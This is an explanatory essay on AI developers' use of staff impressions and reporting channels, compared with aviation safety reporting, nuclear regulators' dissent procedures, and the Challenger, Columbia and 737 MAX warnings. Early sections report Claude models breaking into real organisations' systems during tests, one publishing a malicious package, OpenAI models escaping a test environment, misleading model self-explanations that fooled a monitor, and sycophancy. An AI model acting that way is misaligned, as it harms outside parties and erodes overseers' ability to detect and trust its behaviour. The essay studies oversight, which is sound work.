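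Anthropic did become more worried about a different risk, that models would act on aims their developers did not intend. According to the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report. The reason was a series of incidents during its cybersecurity tests that staff failed to notice at the time.

### What staff did not notice

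In its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) counted everyday use by its staff as a safeguard. Employees who notice something strange can click a thumbs-down button or post in a Slack channel, and are especially likely to do so in their first few days with a new model. The company expected ordinary use to be "one of the main ways" it would find out if a model attempted sabotage. If so, a lack of reports from staff is evidence that the model is not attempting it.

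Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes the same channels but no longer includes that expectation. It also says that staff are not very alert when they approve commands for Claude to run on their computers. Almost all the commands are harmless, so people stop looking closely, and most staff have set the tool to make code changes without approval.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' task was to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no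 internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

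Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems, and nobody at the company knew this when it published the staff survey the following month. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic concedes that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

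In most of these incidents nobody was watching, so they do not show that staff had poor intuition. The model worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours in each run, whereas the 2025 statement was about people using a model interactively. If nobody sees how a model behaves, staff will be silent whether it behaves well or badly, so their silence is not evidence either way. This will apply to a growing share of models' work as they do more of it unsupervised.

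In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, which was the explanation the models gave in their written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that claim after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. It now thinks the reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the model to continue. An automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript also accepted the simulation explanation. A tester who forms an impression mainly from a model's own explanations could be misled in the same way.

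### If calm counts, alarm should count too

Anthropic accepted its employees' sense that a model was not close to replacing them, and an executive's hard-to-explain judgement, as evidence of safety. A company that does this seems bound to accept impressions of danger as evidence too, without demanding measurements that it didn't require for impressions of safety.

Part of this argument is mathematical. Before a survey, a company's estimate of the chance of danger has to equal the average of the estimates it would hold after a calm result and after a worried one, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is:

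P(danger) = P(calm) × P(danger | calm) + P(worried) × P(danger | worried)

A calm survey result can justify lowering a risk estimate only if a worried result would have raised it. Suppose a company puts the chance of danger at 10%, expects a calm result 80% of the time, and would lower its estimate to 5% if it got one. It must then raise the estimate to 30% after a worried result, because 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If the company would explain away any worried result and stay at 10%, it must also stay at 10% after a calm one.

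Calm and alarm may still deserve different weight. A company could reply that calm is usually about a model's abilities, while alarm is usually about its hidden aims. Its staff watch the model attempt their own work every day, so they have had plenty of feedback on what it can't do, but someone who senses a hidden aim has had almost no feedback on whether such impressions are right. The company also chose whom to survey and asked them all the same question, whereas alarm tends to come from people who volunteer it, and any large workforce will include a few worried people.

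That is a good reason to give an employee's fear that the model is hiding its aims less weight than a colleague's report that the model keeps failing at their job. But it doesn't justify what happened with Opus 4.6, where the five employees who were worried and the eleven who weren't had answered the same question about the same ability. If anything, a success is firmer evidence than a failure, because better tools might turn a failure into a success. Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well on the code-speed test with the experimental scaffold as with the standard one. A company can easily avoid relying on volunteers by asking everyone whether the model makes them uneasy.

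### How to run the survey

A company should collect people's answers privately, before they discuss the model with each other or see its test scores. Discussion would probably make their answers more correlated, and so less informative as a group. People who know the scores may partly repeat them. The company should also date the answers so that hindsight can't influence them, just as it couldn't influence the Mayo Clinic nurses' scores. The first days of internal use would be a good time to ask, since Anthropic's staff are most inclined to report problems then. The company could ask again once people know the model better.

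Staff should answer with probabilities from 0 to 100%, as METR proposed, or with bands that are narrow at the low end. A company that would delay a release at a 5% chance of a serious defect learns nothing useful from an answer of "under 50%". Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance by feel, but the difference between 1% and 30% matters a lot.

Wording can change the results completely, as it did when Pöyry and colleagues asked Finnish parents both how worried they were and whether something was seriously wrong. A company should ask staff whether anything about the model bothers them and, separately, how likely they think a serious fault is. It could also test its wording by asking half the staff what the model can do and the other half what it can't. If the two halves give very different estimates, the wording is influencing the answers. This test would show little with only 16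 people, which is another reason to ask more people.

The survey should record how many hours each person has used the model, for what kind of work, and in which version. According to Anthropic's Risk Report, the Opus 4.6 answers were based partly on experience with versions other than the final one. With these details, the company could compare heavy users with everyone else instead of deciding in advance whose opinion is more representative. If the people who know the model best are also the most worried, an average over all staff would hide that.

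Calm and worried respondents should get the same follow-up. If there is time for only ten conversations, five should be with people who gave reassuring answers. The interviewer should have no stake in the release and, if possible, not know how the person first answered. The interviewer should ask about particular incidents, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses, because this might turn a vague impression into something the company can test. The company should publish the answers from before and after the follow-up, and count anyone who never gave a clear answer as missing.

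A worried answer may delay colleagues' work and perhaps lower the value of the employee's own shares, so managers should not see who said what. But somebody needs to know the names to follow up and to check over time whose impressions turn out to be right. An outside organisation could hold the names, conduct the interviews and give the company only totals and whatever details respondents agree to share. In a group of 16, a job title and a number of hours may be enough to identify someone, so the totals should not be broken down too finely.

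The company should also decide beforehand what result would change its mind. Anthropic set no cut-off for the Opus 4.6 survey, and expected only that a model over the threshold would get "many affirmative responses". After seeing the answers, it had to decide whether five out of 16 counted as many.

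## Reporting systems that accept concerns without proof

A staff survey collects impressions only when the company asks for them. Someone who becomes uneasy a month later, or about something the survey left out, needs a way to raise the concern without proving it first. American aviation has had a system for this since 1976, and the US nuclear regulator has a different one for its own staff.

### The near miss that only one airline heard about

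On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Safety specialists call this a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. United told its own pilots about it, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

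The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. The FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as having recognised that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA to act as a neutral third party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA receiving the reports.

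### What happens to a report

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics, drone operators and anyone else with an interest can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The report can describe something that went wrong or a hazard that has not yet caused trouble, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA asks people to describe what they saw or did, and does not expect them to have investigated it.

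Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can often tell whether an odd-sounding report makes sense. They decide whether somebody needs an immediate warning and whether the report deserves a full analysis. They combine different people's reports of the same event into one record, and may phone the person who wrote a report to clear up anything they don't understand.

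They can do this because the reports are confidential but not anonymous. The top of the form is a strip with the person's name and address, so for a short time an expert can ask them the kind of questions that helped the neonatal nurses put their cues into words. After the analysis, NASA removes everything that could identify the person, sends the strip back to them as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. It then no longer has a name to give to an employer or a regulator.

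After NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter, it cannot keep a record of whose reports turn out to be right. This limitation matters more for reports of unease than for reports about taxiways, because an AI company would want to keep such a record of its testers' hunches.

The strip also gives people a selfish reason to report. If a pilot has broken a rule and reported it, the FAA may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

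- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The protection applies whether or not the report leads to anything, but it covers only FAA penalties for the person's own mistake. The program's only protection against an employer who resents the report is that NASA keeps the person's name secret. The ten-day limit probably also makes the accounts more accurate, since most people will write while they still remember the event and before they know its consequences.

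### Alerts, and how few reports lead to one

When a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever can fix it. It sends Alert Bulletins for urgent problems and For Your Information notices for the rest, and it discusses some of both with the FAA and others in a monthly teleconference. NASA has no power to make anyone act on them.

One 2023 notice concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait for clearance to continue. An FAA office checked and found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop at one navigation beacon. The office told the control centre and expected to have the charts corrected by October. A mismatch like this is easy to fix once somebody mentions it, but a person with only one of the charts cannot see it.

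Another notice that year was about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met standards, but the markings might be hard to see in bad weather. It decided to repaint the large X on the pavement, make it bigger and move it nearer the runway. If a model has passed every required test but still bothers its testers, a release manager could likewise act on their concerns.

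NASA chose these cases as examples of success, so they show that alerts can work but not how often they do. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA had issued just over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and NASA issued 36 alerts.

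That ratio is tolerable because most reports take only a little of two analysts' time. It would not be if every report grounded an aircraft. Reports that don't lead to an alert still have some use. NASA publishes a selection in an online database, where people have run more than 420,000 searches since 2006, and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter. It also uses the reports for research on subjects such as fatigue and runway incursions.

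Reading these reports costs money. In an old article, InvestigateWest reported that a team of about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them for the public database. The system's director at the time, Linda Connell, said its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept breaking records. If a company invites concerns but doesn't pay people to read them, staff will probably stop sending them.

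### Why a rising count can be good news

NASA warns users of the database that the number of reports about a problem cannot show how common the problem is. The number also depends on how often people notice the problem and choose to report it, and nobody knows either rate. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots submitted 53% of the reports and mechanics submitted 3%, but this does not mean that mechanics rarely encounter hazards.

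Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because far fewer aircraft were flying during the pandemic, not because flying had become that much safer. Counts from the database are even harder to interpret, because it contains only the reports that analysts selected and may combine several people's reports into one record.

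The charter industry's safety foundation, ACSF, had this problem with its own, smaller programme. According to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), its members sent in 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF suggests that the weather, better training and greater safety may all have contributed to the fall, but so may lower participation.

The best-known evidence comes from hospitals. In the 1990s the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared nursing teams, expecting the better-led ones to make fewer medication errors, but they had more errors on record. She attributed this to their greater willingness to talk about mistakes. The study covered only a handful of hospital units, so it doesn't show that well-run teams always report more, but it does show that a manager who rewards the team with the fewest reports could be making a serious mistake.

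The same goes for an AI company where staff concerns about models have doubled in a year. The models may have become worse, or staff may have become more willing to speak, and the count alone doesn't show which. Comparing the reports with problems found in other ways might help. If an audit of old logs keeps finding incidents that nobody reported, the earlier lack of reports was no reason for reassurance, as with the break-ins that nobody at Anthropic had noticed.

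When reporting takes a minute and carries no risk, people report weaker suspicions than they would if they had to risk their careers to make a claim. Each report is then weaker evidence of a fault, but the company hears about more of the real faults.

### A procedure for people who think their agency is wrong

Unlike a pilot who reports a confusing taxiway, an engineer who thinks a regulator has made a mistake is necessarily disagreeing with someone, and may want more than an acknowledgement. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, an employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), a formal objection to a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. Staff use a separate non-concurrence process to object to draft positions.

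Under the DPO procedure in the NRC's management directive (2023), the submitter had to summarise the existing position, explain how their own view differed and why that mattered for safety, say what might happen if the agency ignored their view, and propose alternatives. They also had to rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. Normally they had to discuss the issue with managers before submitting.

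The form doesn't require proof, but it does require an argument, so someone with only a vague feeling could not have filled it in. Judging by OpenAI's account of April 2025, its testers could not have answered the second question. For less developed worries, the NRC's directive refers employees to an Open Door Policy, which lets any employee take any work-related concern to any manager.

The agency did not accept anonymous DPOs. An employee who did not want to be identified could give an unsigned DPO to a manager who agreed to submit it and relay messages, but the agency could not promise to keep the employee's name secret.

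A panel, normally of three people, then reviewed the objection. One member came from the submitter's suggestions, if there were any. Members were not supposed to have authority over the submitter and, as far as possible, were not to have helped form the disputed position. The panel first agreed with the submitter on a written summary of the issues, which made it harder for the panel to answer a question the submitter had not asked.

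The panel was also told to disregard the submitter's qualifications and possible motives. That makes sense for a written argument, which the panel can check directly. A reviewer can't check bare unease that way, so it matters much more who is uneasy and what experience they have.

The panel's conclusions were not binding. The head of the office that had issued the disputed document, or a deputy, usually made the decision, and might well be reluctant to find fault with the document. But the decision-maker had to give written reasons, and an employee who was still unsatisfied could appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors could not appeal. Submitters who lost still had to carry out any work they were assigned under the decision.

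The process was slow. The agency's target was 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal, about ten months in total, and it did not always meet the target for decisions. In March 2026 it cut that target to 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now rank each case by safety importance and check whether the agency has dealt with the issue before, and reviewers do no other work until they finish the case.

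Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the changes would not make reviews less thorough, but the evidence so far is thin. The agency had tried the faster approach on two cases, which took 7.5 business days on average, but both were non-concurrences, not DPOs. A panel that used to have 75 business days to write its report must also be leaving something out now that it has less time. But King said many of the cases were not very significant for safety, and an answer that arrives after six months may be of little use.

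### Fear of using the channel

The two formal processes together handle about ten cases a year or fewer. One reason may be that NRC staff settle most disagreements informally, as the agency wants them to, but the surveys suggest that fear also keeps the number low.

In 2014 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a small number of people who had filed objections what happened afterwards. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews and 63% felt excluded from work activities, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). A quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before it decided, so some colleagues who aren't afraid to speak up might still stay silent because they expect it to be pointless.

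These are the impressions of a few people, many of whom had presumably lost an argument. A poor review can also have other causes. The inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, audited the non-concurrence process in 2010. In several cases the person's rating had fallen in the period right after they objected, but the auditors could not establish that the objection was the reason.

Most staff never file an objection, and their beliefs about the process may matter more than what happens to those who do. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a study of reprisal that draws on surveys going back to 1994. That year, at least one employee described filing as "suicidal to your career". The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency later rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015.

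Even so, about a third of staff in 2015 believed that using the formal processes harmed people's careers, and about half didn't know. About 15% were unwilling to use them, and 82% of this group gave negative consequences as the reason. A fifth of all staff had heard within the past year of someone who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view. With so few formal cases, one bad story can reach many people. The study treats perceived reprisal as seriously as actual reprisal, because both keep people quiet.

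Managers may not notice when employees lack confidence in a reporting system. When the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) surveyed the agency again, 2,132 of 2,802 employees responded. Respondents who supervised no one rated the processes for differing views significantly lower than the agency did as a whole, while senior managers rated them much higher. An executive's claim that people feel free to raise concerns therefore likely reflects the executive's own experience.

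The NRC also looks for this kind of fear in the companies it regulates. It calls a workplace a "chilled work environment" when several people or whole groups think that management discourages concerns or will punish people for raising them. In 2026 the NRC sent a "chilling effect letter" to the nuclear company Holtec after an inspection found such an environment there (NRC, 2026).

### What AI developers have instead

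Anthropic's staff can report odd behaviour through the thumbs-down button and Slack channel. The company's February 2026 Risk Report lists these under "informal monitoring", in an appendix that also covers security monitoring and automatic checks on Claude's coding work. These channels are as undemanding as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and probably quicker to use. OpenAI's staff had something similar in 2025, according to employees who described a Slack channel on sycophancy.

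The companies have had more formal channels too, but mainly for misconduct. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report was about the executive in charge. OpenAI said in the same year that its staff could use an anonymous integrity hotline. A tester who is uneasy about a model that has passed every required test has no breach to report. If they report their concern anonymously anyway, it may be hard to ask them what they saw.

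Employees could also check what a company tells the public. Any of the five people who first gave worrying answers about Claude Opus 4.6 could have noticed that the Risk Report omitted those answers. But staff can only correct what they can read, and the published version redacts both the title and contents of an appendix, so outsiders have little chance of finding a mistake there. Giving all technical staff the full text, except for real security secrets, would let the people most likely to spot mistakes look for them.

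The largest gap compared with aviation is that each AI company runs its own reporting channels. Staff have to trust the employer whose release they may be delaying, and a warning to one company's managers may not reach anyone else. Pilots at United and TWA were in the same position in 1974. Anthropic checked its own tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which was too serious to keep private. A near miss at OpenAI might never have become public. NASA's list of American fields that have adopted similar systems includes railways, healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity, but not AI development.

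A shared system would be harder to run for AI than for aviation. An analyst can delete a pilot's name and keep the description of the taxiway. If only 30 people have used an unreleased model, a report describing it may identify its author even without a name. The report may also contain trade secrets or instructions for getting round a safeguard. NASA's method would probably work better for faults in tests, monitoring and security, which several companies are likely to share, than for an impression of one model's character.

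AI companies could also adopt a waiver like the FAA's. An engineer who discovers that they accidentally gave a model internet access has a strong reason to fix the mistake without telling anyone. A company would lose very little by promising not to punish honest mistakes that people report within ten days, and such mistakes are among the things it most needs to hear about.

AI developers could adopt the NRC's duty to answer concerns. A Slack post by itself does not oblige anyone to reply by a deadline, give reasons or let a second person reconsider. A company could keep concerns easy to raise and require someone outside the release team to ask the worried person what they saw, write down the concern and answer it in writing. Twenty-one business days would be too slow for many model releases. The NRC's two trial cases suggest that a week or two may be enough, at least when the reviewers have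 no other work.

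## Engineers' warnings before accidents, and warnings that came to nothing

Listening to worried engineers promptly and seriously does little good if the listeners want proof that nobody has. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA by telephone that it should not launch Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

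### The seals and the forecast

Each booster on the space shuttle Challenger was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, and the secondary ring was meant to hold if the primary failed. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced it to a joint near the bottom of the right booster, where the seals let gas through.

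When a booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint slightly and widened the gap that the rings had to fill. The primary ring had to move into place almost at once. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, trusted the secondary ring as a backup for only about the first 170 milliseconds. Cold rubber is harder and cold grease is thicker, so he feared that the primary ring would move too slowly and the secondary would then fail to seal. He compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

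The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol calculated that the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985. After that flight, engineers found that gas had blown past the primary rings in both boosters and left the grease between the rings jet black. In a memo later that year, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly wrote of an "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight unless Thiokol put a team on the problem.

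### The teleconference

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. According to testimony in the Rogers Commission's report, Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly had no data and could say only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". He had been trying since October to get measurements of how well cold O-rings spring back.

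NASA's managers had some real objections. Gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. In two tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed in time, though the tests didn't use an actual booster joint. The 53°F limit was just the lowest temperature anyone had tried. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that such a limit might prevent launches until April. NASA officials later said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

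Another NASA official, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to discuss it privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the soot again, and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint. Both gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. A senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. NASA asked whether anyone on the line had more to say, and nobody did.

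Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night it had slipped into trying to show that it was not ready, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the six joints held, so a claim that all six would fail would have been false.

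There was too little data for either side to prove its case, so whichever side had the burden of proof was bound to lose. Requiring proof that a launch will fail also means delaying only when failure is almost certain, although the possible loss of a crew justifies delay at a far lower probability.

Nor could NASA have literally required proof that a launch was safe. No shuttle was ever provably safe, and NASA had a written procedure for accepting the risks that remained. But Thiokol's engineers knew that nobody had flown these seals at anything like this temperature. It would have been reasonable to require whoever wanted to go beyond the tested range to justify it. An AI company could apply the same rule to a model that behaves unlike anything its tests were designed for.

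### Why NASA's reviews had no place for a hunch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision for about a decade, explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that NASA's engineers relied on hunches and intuition in the laboratory, but "the subjective and intuitive were not allowed" when they decided whether to launch. A recommendation had to rest on quantitative analysis. The rule came from the Apollo years and was meant to keep standards high.

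The rule worked badly when the existing numbers were reassuring. The engineers needed data to justify interrupting the schedule, so as long as their figures showed that the boosters were safe to fly, they could not stop to collect data on why the seals were behaving oddly.

Vaughan concluded that the managers had made a mistake while following NASA's own rules, although the commission's report had led many people to believe that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. If they had thought the morning unsafe, they could have waited until that afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F. Vaughan also found that all but two of the engineers agreed that Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade anyone. If Vaughan is right, more conscientious managers might have changed little, because they too would have rejected an argument without numbers.

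### The analysis that nobody did

Some of the missing numbers were available. During the call, people compared the flights with O-ring damage and saw damage at both warm and cold temperatures, but they left out the flights without damage. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses the case to show what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley included the missing flights in their analysis, which covered 23 launches before Challenger. All four launches below 65°F had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250.

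They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with some other quantity. If t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the chance p of damage to any one of the six primary O-rings in these joints is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.085 − 0.1156t))

The formula puts the probability of damage at about 3% at 75°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature the statisticians used for Challenger. (Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the liftoff temperature as 36°F, which would make the probability 72%.) Damage does not usually destroy a shuttle, so the statisticians also estimated how often it would lead both rings to fail. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

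On these figures, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. Waiting was therefore worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay, which it obviously was.

The 13% figure is imprecise because it comes from extending a curve 22 degrees below the coldest launch in the data. The statisticians also knew which part had failed before they started. Boisjoly could not have produced the figure that night, but anyone with a list of all the launches and their temperatures could have made the simple count of cold and warm launches without statistical training.

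Boisjoly had a mechanism, photographs and a small amount of data. This was less than a full argument but more than nervousness, and he was uneasy about the right variable. His listeners treated the lack of a number as a weakness in the warning, when they could have asked what number would settle the matter and how long it would take to get.

### Columbia and the pictures NASA did not take

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now, but could not tell from the images how much damage it had done. They wanted military satellites to photograph the wing while Columbia was in orbit.

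NASA's managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of possible damage to the space shuttle Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says managers cancelled one request and apologised to the Defense Department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels". They told another team to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures without explaining how, but the team needed those pictures to show that the damage was dangerous. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven.

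The board compared this with Challenger and concluded that NASA had twice asked engineers to prove that a flight was unsafe. Vaughan's *Curriculum vitae* (2021) records that she wrote the chapter containing this conclusion, so it is not quite independent support for her account. But Lund and Boisjoly had already testified to the same reversal of the burden of proof in 1986.

NASA managers demanded numbers from people who were worried, but they accepted a reassuring impression from a senior specialist in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. He was so influential that colleagues believed him without question, although the foam had hit a part of the wing made of a different material, on which he was not an expert.

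The case for listening to the engineers is stronger with Columbia than with Challenger, because they asked for a photograph rather than a delay. A false alarm would have used some satellite time and perhaps caused some embarrassment. The accident board also worked out a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home, so the pictures could have made a difference.

*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes an earlier worry about the same danger. In 1988, NASA's head of mission safety and some astronauts told a visiting risk analyst that they were concerned about the shuttle's tiles. The analyst studied the tiles and identified debris from the fuel tank's foam insulation as a threat to them. The worry was well founded, but fifteen years later a neighbouring part failed instead, and by then NASA had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

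### NASA's rule for dissent

After Columbia, NASA created a procedure, now called Formal Dissent, for people who disagree with a decision. They can accept the decision, object but support it, or object and ask a higher level of management to review it. If they ask for a review, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and present them together. A dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator.

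The procedure requires sound reasons but not a calculation, so Boisjoly could probably have used it. Someone with only a bad feeling about a launch would have struggled to use it, and would have had the same trouble at the nuclear regulator.

In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both went on record against launching because foam could still break off some parts of the fuel tank. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch, and the crew returned safely.

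The safe return does not show that the two dissenters were wrong. Even with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, which is far too high for a launch, a safe return would be likely. The case is much less famous than Challenger.

### A worried manager at Boeing

A warning can come before a disaster without being about its cause. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 MAX factory near Seattle, emailed the head of the 737 programme to recommend stopping production. "All my internal warning bells are going off," Pierson wrote, adding that for the first time he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane.

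Boeing was increasing production while parts arrived late, and exhausted employees were working overtime and doing jobs out of order. Pierson feared that they would build a defect into an aircraft. Boeing did not stop the line. A 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed that October, and another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The main cause of both 737 MAX crashes was a design fault. Software called MCAS relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor gave a false reading. Even a perfectly run factory with well-rested workers would have built the same software into every plane.

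Pierson has argued that production problems may explain why the sensors failed on such new aircraft. The evidence is mixed. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor on the Lion Air plane was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Ethiopian investigators blamed the second failure on electrical faults dating from production, but American and French investigators thought something, probably a bird, had hit the sensor.

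Pierson may have been right that Boeing was putting its schedule ahead of safety, and that the same attitude had affected the design of MCAS. If so, his unease was evidence about the company, though not about the part that failed. Stopping production to inspect the factory might not have led anyone to MCAS. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position if they disliked the April 2025 model's tone without recognising it as flattery.

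### Nobody counts the worries before safe launches

All these warnings are known because something went wrong or nearly did. After an accident, investigators search the files for people who warned of it, and in a large organisation doing dangerous work they will almost always find some. If a different part had failed, they would have found different memos. Nobody searches the files after a safe flight, so a collection of accidents can make engineers' unease seem to predict disasters even if it is no more common before disasters than before successes.

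Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, reports that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference before the Challenger launch, and that the commission called only the seven who had opposed it to testify. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room had made a single positive statement for launching, but the public never heard from the engineers who had been in favour.

Boisjoly's 1985 memo also looks less exceptional in context. Vaughan found that NASA used "catastrophe" as an official category for the consequences of a part failing, and that more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the booster seals. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had certified the boosters as an acceptable risk on earlier flights. Boisjoly's mention of a very real fear does not read like official jargon, but anyone assessing it would need to know how many people had written something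 similar about the other 700 parts.

Investigators also overlook successful warnings, because a prevented accident leaves nothing to investigate. NASA delayed launches so often that the press mocked it, and the same booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay. Some of those delays may have prevented accidents.

The objection is weaker against the warning given the night before the launch. According to Vaughan, engineers had never before recommended against a launch on the eve of the flight. Their warning can't have been routine grumbling if they had given none like it before the 24 earlier shuttle flights, although that record is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 12%. Unease may have been widespread at NASA, but this form of it was rare, which gave managers a reason to take it seriously without knowing how the flight would end.

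### Two AI alarms that looked excessive

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse or to impersonate others. It had samples of the model's writing to support this fear, but no measurement of how much harm a release would cause, and it said it was unsure whether withholding the model was right.

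OpenAI released larger versions in stages, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had built and published a similar model. Many researchers had thought the alarm overblown from the start, and some called it a publicity stunt.

People still dispute whether OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. Its defenders say the delay gave people time to study misuse and build detectors, so caution may partly explain why little harm followed. People have since used stronger models for spam and propaganda, which suggests that OpenAI predicted the right kind of danger but expected it from the wrong model. The nine-month delay also had few downsides. But a forecast that can come true with any later model is hard to prove wrong, and it didn't help much in deciding what to do about GPT-2.

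Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, raised an alarm based on a more personal impression. While testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language, he became convinced that it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own. He told executives in April 2022 and went public in June, publishing conversations in which LaMDA called itself a person and said it feared being switched off. Google replied that its reviewers had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty of evidence against it, and fired him in July.

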